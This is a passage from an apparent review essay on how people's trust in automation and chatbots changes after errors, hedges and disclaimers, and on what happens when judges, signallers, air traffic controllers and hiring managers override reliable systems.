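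Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the changes one decision at a time. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one they hadn't. Participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an aid and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

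| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

A simple average of these rows gives a fall of 4.3 points after wrong advice and a rise of 1.6 after right advice, a ratio of about 2.7. It is tempting to call this a bias, but someone who did nothing except count outcomes would also react more strongly to failures. Suppose a person's estimate of an aid's reliability is *m*, and that it carries as much weight as *n* past outcomes. Then

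one right output raises the estimate by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1),

one wrong output lowers it by *m*/(*n* + 1).

The person therefore needs *m*/(1 − *m*) correct outputs to recover from one wrong one. That is 4 if they believe the aid is 80% reliable and 19 if they believe it is 95% reliable. The students recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, as we would expect if they initially thought the aid was right about 95% of the time. Their loss of trust may have been sensible, though a trust rating is not an estimate of reliability and needn't follow the same arithmetic.

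The formula also explains why early failures lower trust so much. If someone's estimate of 90% rests on the equivalent of nine outcomes, one failure lowers it to 81%. If it rests on 99 outcomes, the same failure lowers it only to 89.1%. A new user should therefore react more strongly to a failure than an experienced one. But for someone who follows the formula, the order of outcomes doesn't affect the final estimate, so after a year, a failure on the first day should matter no more than one on the last day.

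Other results of the memory experiment also don't fit the idea that participants carefully counted the aid's successes and failures. When a participant was initially right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the aid's answer but by 3.7 if they kept their own, although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant had initially been wrong. And the size of the changes didn't depend significantly on whether the aid was 70% or 90% reliable. For someone counting outcomes, a failure should have lowered trust by about 2.3 times as much as a success raised it at 70% reliability, and by 9 times as much at 90%.

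Because of outcome bias, people forgive an error more readily if they catch it, so a trainee who spots every planted failure may leave training with more trust in the system than one who misses them. The first trainee presumably needs the lesson less. But in real work, a string of errors that colleagues happened to catch could leave trust higher than if the same errors had caused harm.

By the end of the 40 trials, participants' trust had come to reflect which aid was better, averaging 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% one and 82 for the 90% one. But as with the doctors' ratings, a score of 57 doesn't show whether people trusted the 70% reliable aid too little.

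### People who expect all or nothing

One error can also reduce trust much more in some people than in others. Merritt and colleagues describe research on the "perfect automation schema", a tendency to regard automation as infallible. A questionnaire separated two parts of it: high expectations of how well automation will perform, and the belief that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust fell after an error.

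This makes sense on the counting model. Someone with high expectations who sees an error can lower their estimate of the system's accuracy from 98% to 96%. Someone who recognises only perfect and useless systems would have to class a system that is right 96% of the time as useless after seeing one error. For such people, a demonstration of failure could replace overtrust with disuse. Explaining beforehand that a useful system makes some errors would probably help.

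*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports cases in which clinicians' trust in an AI declined significantly after they saw it make errors, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. If the clinicians already knew that range, they learned little new from the errors.

### When reliability changes

Early failures can keep trust low after a system has improved. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, participants identified the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. The second group's trust began high and appropriately declined as the aid got worse. Trust also declined in the first group, even though the aid was improving. In a second experiment,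 where reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust increased.

Part of the decline in trust was justified. People who expect a fairly good aid should trust it less when they find that it is wrong half the time. But even someone who remembered every outcome and counted them all equally would be slow to recognize the aid's improvement. If reliability rose steadily from 50% to 100%, the aid would have been right in 75% of all trials by the end, even though it no longer made errors. To keep up, a person has to give recent outcomes more weight than old ones.

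Yang and colleagues' results suggest why the starting point might matter. If trust falls 4.3 points after each wrong output and rises 1.6 after each right one, it falls on balance whenever the aid is right less than about 73% of the time. An aid that starts at 50% spends a long time below that level, while one that starts at 70% soon rises above it. The match is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different tasks and because trust can't keep changing by fixed steps without eventually passing the end of the scale.

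Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. This conflicts with using early failures to keep people alert. An organisation that lets staff see a weak early version may make them wary, as intended, but they may then ignore the much better version that replaces it. The risk is less clear for a reliable system that fails once at the start, because the students in the spacecraft simulation slowly regained most of their trust. The annotation experiment, which began with three wrong suggestions, showed that first impressions don't always matter.

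### Planting failures in everyday work

If the effect of a failure wears off, an organisation could keep renewing it by planting failures in ordinary work. Airport security has a related practice called threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon or a bomb into an X-ray of real luggage. The screener then learns that the item was fictitious and whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get regular feedback, and managers get a record of which threats each screener misses.

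However, the inserted weapon tests the screener, not an automated aid. Because nothing in the exercise gives wrong advice, a screener who misses the weapon learns that they weren't looking carefully enough, which is a reason to trust themselves less. To lower trust in an aid, the software would have to plant errors in the aid's advice, such as marking a bag "clear" when it contained a fictitious gun.

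Planted errors of this kind avoid one objection to false reliability figures, because they change the error rate users face as well as their beliefs about it. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants nine more errors in every 1,000. Users now see wrong outputs 1% of the time, and the organisation can truthfully tell them so. They would trust the aid less than it deserves, but their trust would match the outputs they have to judge. By the simple cost model for checking, a tenfold increase in failures justifies about three times as many checks.

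The drawbacks of planting errors are easier to overlook. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 10 real errors and 90 planted ones, and the planted errors make users careful enough to accept 10% of wrong outputs instead of 30%. Users then accept one real error instead of three. If they also reject an extra 1% of the 9,900 right outputs, they wrongly reject 99 more. The programme is then worthwhile only if accepting an error does about 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Users who respond by checking, as the engineering students seem to have done, may reject far fewer right outputs, and the main drawback is then the time they spend. The organisation also needs a reliable way to withdraw accepted planted errors before they do harm.

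How often to plant errors depends on whether the aim is to keep trust low or to keep people checking. Trust among the engineering students recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, so keeping it low might take about one planted error in every 20 outputs. The students kept checking after their trust recovered, which suggests that rarer errors could be enough to maintain checking. But the whole session lasted two hours, and planted errors would have to work for months. They would also have to resemble the aid's real errors. Evidence from the spacecraft simulation suggests that planting only missed faults would leave people just as ready to accept a wrong diagnosis.

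## Do disclaimers and hedged answers make chatbot users more careful?

Disclaimers and expressions of doubt have often led people to follow fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers, but in several experiments people also followed fewer of its right ones. Most chatbot users never train with an instructor who plants failures, so developers have tried to make them careful through the answers themselves. A developer can attach the same disclaimer to every answer, have the model begin some answers with "I'm not sure, but", or colour the words with the lowest confidence scores.

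### Doubt that tracks errors

A hedge, meaning a phrase that expresses doubt, helps a user tell wrong answers from right ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge, and *b* the share of right answers that do. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is then

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and hedges 80% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones. About 40% of its hedged answers are then wrong, compared with 2.5% of its unhedged ones. A user who trusts the hedged answers less has better specificity, in Lee and See's sense, and needn't trust the chatbot any less overall.

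If the chatbot hedges every answer, *a* and *b* are both 1, and hedged answers are wrong 10% of the time, the same as its answers overall. Hedging everything can correct overtrust or cause undertrust, depending on how far it lowers users' trust. If the chatbot instead hedges only the answers that are more likely to be wrong, it lowers trust only in those answers.

Language models have not been good at expressing uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings, including a 2025 study by Ulmer and others in which models hedged little because they favoured sounding helpful and decisive. Eikema and others, also in 2025, found that models used hedging words inconsistently, although further training improved this. In a 2023 study by Harsha and others, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. The 2023 result is old for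 this field, but users have little reason to treat an unhedged answer as safe when a model hedges rarely and inconsistently.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges change what people do with an answer. They asked 404 online participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants worked without AI. The others saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine and adapted from Microsoft Copilot's real answers. Four of the eight answers were right. One AI group saw no hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). All participants could search the web.

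Participants who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 81% of the time and were right 64% of the time. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 75% and raised accuracy to 73%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 78% and accuracy was 68%, and neither was clearly different from the figures without hedges. People who worked without AI were right 74% of the time, so first-person hedges removed most of the loss of accuracy from using the AI.

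First-person hedges also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers, from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. An AI that answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly does no better than chance, so the hedges probably reduced overtrust without producing undertrust.

Kim and colleagues also compared hedged answers with unhedged ones within the two groups that saw hedges. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

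| Wording of the hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise. They complicate the conclusion that first-person wording works better, because the impersonal hedge made more difference to the answer it was attached to, both when it helped and when it hurt. Part of the first-person group's advantage came from answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and unhedged, this group was right 44% of the time, against 33% for the group that never saw a hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of all of them, much as a general warning would. These participants also reported less desire to use the system. However, the groups may have differed by chance.

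Hedges did prompt some checking. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

If an AI is wrong half the time, hedging every answer affects as many wrong answers as right ones. With a more accurate system, it matters much more which answers are hedged. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people react to each hedge as the first-person group did. Hedging every answer would prevent about 8 errors and cause 27. Hedging 80 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones, as in the earlier example, would prevent about 7 errors and cause 4. People might respond more strongly once they learned that the hedges were informative, which would increase both numbers. Kim and colleagues advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty, at least until there is more research.

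### A disclaimer, coloured words and a missing answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of making people hesitate before they accept a chatbot's advice. Each of their 400 online participants attempted two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was as likely to be wrong as right, and the advice about the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

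A control group saw a recommendation and a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer that they should verify the information because the model might not have their full context. For a third group, the researchers coloured words red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group had to work out the recommendation for themselves. Their LSAT advice gave reasons for an option without naming it, and their advice about the jars left out the final calculation.

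To measure appropriate reliance, Bo, Wan and Anderson looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. They divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means they were better at telling good advice from bad. For the jars, good advice was any advice closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate. In the table, people count as following advice if they moved more than halfway toward it.

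| Advice shown | LSAT: bad advice followed | LSAT: good advice rejected | LSAT: ratio | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected | Jars: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% | 1.17 | 61% | 20% | 1.32 |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 1.62 | 53% | 26% | 1.38 |
| With coloured words | 38% | 48% | 1.35 | 58% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Without the answer | 37% | 42% | 1.54 | 45% | 55% | 1.01 |

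On the LSAT questions, coloured words led people to follow 18 fewer of every 100 pieces of bad advice but reject 14 more of every 100 pieces of good advice. The second change could be due to chance. If both estimates are right and the two errors are equally harmful, the coloured words do more good than harm only when good advice makes up less than about 56% of disagreements.

Even that threshold is generous, because the study counted a switch from one wrong LSAT option to another as over-reliance, although it didn't lower the participant's accuracy. First answers were wrong 64% of the time, so there were many chances for such harmless switches. None of the three changes made a clear difference to final accuracy on either task. On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. People who always chose the better of the two answers would have reached 62%.

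Leaving out the answer did the most harm on the jars. If any movement toward the advice counts as following it, people who had to finish the calculation rejected 33% of good advice, compared with 9% in the control group. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest that some people didn't think the arithmetic was worth the effort. With coloured words, people still moved toward good advice, but the share who moved almost all the way to it fell from 47% to 30%.

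The disclaimer on the LSAT questions was the only change that clearly improved the ratio. People followed less bad advice and, if anything, more good advice. Their confidence also rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice, which happened in no other LSAT group. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so people can act on a reminder to verify, whereas they can't verify a jellybean count when some jellybeans are hidden behind others.

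However, the evidence for this success is weak. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of 0.04, but it was one of twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, with no correction for the number of tests. The published p-values never exceed 0.5, even where two groups had the same result, which suggests that the tests were one-sided. If so, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Researchers should repeat the experiment with more than two LSAT questions before developers rely on the result.

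The disclaimer did not clearly lower trust. Participants who saw it rated the advice less helpful than the control group did, but not significantly less accurate. Only the coloured words lowered the accuracy ratings. As with Vicente and Matute's general warning, people may have changed how they handled the advice without changing their opinion of its source. It is also unclear from the ratings whether anyone's trust fell below the true accuracy of 50%.

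### A disclaimer on a tutor

A classroom experiment supports the same conclusion but provides less evidence about correct advice. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave a tutor based on GPT-4 to students in a databases course at a Canadian university. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information.

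The tutor lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of a possible 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimer lost an average of 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others, but this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.06). Those who saw the disclaimer also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they were explaining their own reasoning more.

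Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. But as in the tissue task, people would have done better on average by ignoring the AI, and the study did not separately measure how students treated correct advice. The students were also wary before the experiment, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7.

Their comments show a practical problem with using a disclaimer to get users to check answers, since it doesn't make checking any easier. Several wanted the tutor to cite the textbook or lectures so that they could verify its claims. Some wanted the instructor to guarantee its accuracy, and one wanted any mistakes to count against the tutor, not the student.

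### Coloured words can reassure

In a later experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that marking uncertain words can increase reliance. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links and search the web. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by how uncertain the model was about them.

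People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also made people check less for themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for better judgement to show.

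The result for shaded words conflicts with the experiment on LSAT questions, where colouring made people follow the advice less. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words had been checked. In the medical experiment, people could also set the shading threshold themselves, which may have made the display seem more reliable.

Both experiments measured uncertainty by the probability the model gave each word, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" while giving a false date a very high probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson did not tell participants that the colours came from word probabilities, so a participant could easily have assumed that an uncoloured sentence was well supported. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept examples in which the uncertainty display was misleading, because current methods often show high confidence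 in wrong answers. Their experiment therefore tests the displays that developers can readily build. A display that tracked errors closely might have a very different effect.

### Honesty and repetition

A disclaimer could also backfire if people take it as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust and that some readers took them to mean that the AI knew its own limits. In this survey, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5.

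The study deserves little weight. Its published results compare trust between subjects, and between passages with and without persuasive language, but not between passages with and without a disclaimer. Participants did rate how much they thought the disclaimer had influenced them, but they gave a banner at the top 3.26 out of 5 and gave 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't tell us much about real disclaimers. The claim about honesty rests on written comments, and participants did not have to make a decision that could turn out right or wrong.

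Some people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also explained the hedges in unexpected ways, such as by saying that the system was trying to appear thoughtful or avoid liability. But 102 of the 186 who saw hedges thought the system could not answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Some readers probably do take doubt as a sign of honesty, but in this larger and better-designed study, ratings of the system's trustworthiness were about the same with and without hedges.

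Repetition may be a more serious problem. Villavicencio and colleagues say warnings about mistakes are ubiquitous on the major chatbot platforms, so regular users have seen them many times. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a disclaimer on every answer is a false alarm 19 times out of 20, and users may learn to ignore it the way operators ignore a detector that is usually wrong.

Both papers acknowledge that the effect may wear off, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure this. Participants in the LSAT experiment saw the disclaimer on four questions, and the classroom study covered a single assignment. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest varying the disclaimers within a conversation or showing them only when errors are especially likely. The second approach would direct users' doubt to the answers most likely to be wrong, provided the developer can predict which ones those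 are.

### What users do in real conversations

In records of ordinary chatbot use, disclaimers and expressions of doubt often come before a user's question or objection. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

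The ratio of checking to accepting was 47% higher after an answer with a disclaimer than after one without, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 67% higher. For expressions of uncertainty, the increases were only 10% and 4%. These figures are adjusted for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation.

The association between disclaimers and user challenges isn't good evidence that disclaimers make people careful, because the disclaimers weren't randomly assigned. Models may add them to weaker answers or on more sensitive questions, where users would challenge the answer anyway. Partial refusals had a stronger association with challenges, with a ratio about twice as high, but those users may just have been annoyed. The records also don't include whether an answer was right, so a challenge could have been a good correction or a rejection of sound advice.

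Biswas and Lin could barely predict what a user would do next from the wording of an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, all the features of the answers together scored 0.55, while the user's opening topic and aim, together with the position in the conversation, scored 0.59. Responses to doubt also varied with the type of task. Users who wanted technical help checked slightly more and challenged less when answers were uncertain, perhaps because a hedge about a software fault prompts a further question.

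Users in these records did much of their checking by asking the same chatbot again. A user who types "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the model that may have made the mistake. Outside evidence was often harder to reach, since about 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority but only 1.3% contained a web address. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw on screen. Even so, a reminder to verify an answer is of limited use if the answer gives the reader no source to check.

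## What happens to reliable automation when operators distrust it?

In the few workplaces where researchers have tracked the outcomes, workers who override reliable automation usually get worse results than they would by following it. Those who override it well tend to have useful information that the system lacks.

Few organisations have lowered trust on purpose, so most workplace evidence shows what people do once they distrust a system. Some of it doesn't even establish distrust, because court and company records show overrides but rarely how much anyone trusted the system. People also overrule systems they trust, because they have more information or want a different result.

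### Alarms that are usually false

People who distrust an alarm when it sounds respond late or not at all, while those who distrust its silence keep checking the equipment. Alarm researchers use "compliance" for responding when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for leaving the equipment unchecked while it is silent, which is a narrower sense of reliance than usual.

False alarms give people a reason to comply less when an alarm sounds, and missed faults give them a reason to check more when none does. In the spacecraft simulation, participants whose aid had missed faults during practice did check more when no alarm was sounding, which can catch faults the alarm misses. Doubting an alarm saves effort if the alarm is false but loses time if it is real. A warning about an alarm's errors could therefore help or harm, depending on whether it leads people to doubt the alarm or its silence.

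Designers can exchange missed faults for false alarms by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Let *p* be the share of cases that are faulty, *H* the share of faulty cases that set off the alarm, and *F* the share of sound cases that do. The share of alarms that are real is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If only one case in 1,000 is faulty, sound cases are so common that even a tiny false-alarm rate (*F*) produces many false alarms. With a hit rate (*H*) of 99% and *F* at 1%, only about one alarm in eleven is real. To make half of the alarms real, the designer has to cut *F* to about 0.09%. If the detector's evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, the stricter threshold this requires also lowers *H* to about 94%. Over a million cases, false alarms fall from 9,990 to about 940, but missed faults rise from 10 to about 61.

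Designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer the lower threshold because a missed fault can kill someone. In this example, it detects 51 more faults, but those faults can be repaired only if operators respond to the alarm. If the false alarms lead operators to ignore more than about 5% of the real ones, they will deal with fewer faults than they would with the higher threshold.

### Looking for a cry-wolf effect

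Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that it occurs in health care and equipment monitoring, and that some accounts partly blame it for aircraft collisions. They looked for it in air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft are likely to pass too close to each other.

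*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper, examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts at five air traffic control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real ones or that responses were slower. Aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common.

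Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the conflict developing on their own displays, so they didn't need to decide whether to believe the alert. This probably explains much of the result, and it suggests that false alarms do less harm when operators can easily check them against other evidence. The results were less reassuring for conflicts that were harder to visualise. Controllers depended more on the alert to notice these conflicts but complied with it less.

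The study also had limited power to detect a small effect, because only about 270 of the 495 alerts were real. If false alarms had tripled the share of real alerts that controllers overlooked, from 1% to 3%, the difference would have been a handful of alerts. The study also compared only moderate rates of false alerts with high ones, since the lowest rate was 28%.

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. That is a sensible way to estimate how many alerts distract controllers for no benefit. But a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored might count as a nuisance, so the estimates can't rule out a cry-wolf effect, in which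 frequent nuisance alerts lead controllers to ignore real ones.

Distrust of one alarm could also spread to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace, warns of this risk when a frequently false alert sounds the same as other alarms. A controller who has learned to ignore the sound may then ignore a good alarm too. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, people could easily tell missed faults from the aid's diagnoses, and they kept their doubts about the missed faults separate from their opinion of the diagnoses.

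People can also fail to act on a correct alarm without distrusting it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but the pilots apparently did not realise the aircraft had stalled. Kahn and colleagues partly blame a flurry of other alerts, which made the situation very hard to understand. Someone who looked only at the unanswered warning could easily mistake the crew's confusion for distrust.

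### Railway signallers who step in

Operators can reject some of a system's decisions without switching it off. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced British railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which late trains should go first. The signallers rarely turned it off completely, and more often disabled it on one section of track or set a route themselves before the system could.

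Balfe and colleagues watched signallers at four centres for 90 minutes and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. Some signallers intervened much more than others, even when workstation conditions were very similar. Groups with different levels of intervention also answered some of the trust questions differently. The strongest difference was in how well signallers said they understood the automation, whereas laboratory studies have usually found its reliability and competence to matter most.

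This difference makes sense for a system that has run safely for decades. Signallers know that it works, but it doesn't display which route it will set next, so they predict its decisions from experience. Signallers who can't predict them may step in as a precaution. Displaying the next route might reduce these interventions without changing how reliable anyone thinks the system is.

Balfe and colleagues count the interventions as disuse, which is right only if the automation would have done as well or better without them. A signaller who knows about a problem that isn't in the timetable may prevent a delay by stepping in. The study compared interventions with trust, not with delays, so it doesn't show how many of them were mistakes.

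### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions provide better evidence about outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judges received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again before trial. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

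By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, outcomes the researchers call misconduct, so it is easier to tell whether an override was a mistake. But a judge may also override the algorithm because they are willing to accept more risk, which doesn't reflect how well they predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores.

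The judge may have detained some of those 80, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by comparing judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a given level, and the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what it would have been if everyone below that level had gone free. The researchers extrapolated from judges with different release rates to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for many score levels.

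At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. Since 83% of defendants went free before trial, this amounts to roughly 750 extra cases over three and a half years. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

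The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm without trusting it more than less skilled judges did. Both groups overrode it at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

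These results are a serious problem for any plan to lower trust across a workforce. If the additional overrides were as good as each judge's existing ones, one judge in ten would make better decisions and nine would make worse ones. A court also could not easily reserve overrides for the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

The less skilled judges also reacted more strongly to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. This had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate at a given release rate. The algorithm was not necessarily at fault in the earlier case, but the finding suggests that a memorable failure can make people more cautious without making them better at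 recognising risk.

The study's main weakness is that it depends on extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed only the best or worst possible behaviour from detained defendants, without using the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who underperformed could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got similar results with several extrapolation methods and several definitions of misconduct, but they didn't measure trust, so we can't tell whether the judges thought the algorithm was inaccurate or thought they knew better in a particular case.

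A follow-up also suggests that more compliance may not bring the expected benefit. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The judges may have given up overrides that did little harm. Replacing a judge's whole ranking of defendants with the algorithm's is a much larger change than following a few more recommendations.

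Doctors who depart from written guidelines have a similarly mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do. Expertise is one possible reason, so a departure from a guideline isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

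### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face the same problem when managers can ignore a test of job applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

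The researchers mainly judged hires by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms, since the median worker left after 99 days and had spent several weeks of that in paid training. The test predicted who would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose that ten green and five yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. The manager has hired each of the two yellows over seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions out of a possible 50, or 28%. The average in the study was 22%.

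Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with jobs that were 6% to 7% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, more exceptions should have gone with longer jobs. Introducing the test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. The study estimates that the test lengthened jobs by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

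Some of these exceptions may not have been real, because the researchers couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The pattern persisted when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of green applicants.

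They also compared applicants hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same managers passed over at first and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. These comparisons may somewhat overstate the test's value, since managers who returned to the applicants they had rejected could have picked the best of them.

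In the firms that recorded output per hour, which covered about a quarter of all hires, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, whose faster work might have justified their shorter stays. They conclude that bias or error often led managers to overrule the test. Distrust of the test is only one possible cause. A manager who prefers applicants of a certain background might overrule a test they consider accurate.

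### Merchants who keep products in stock

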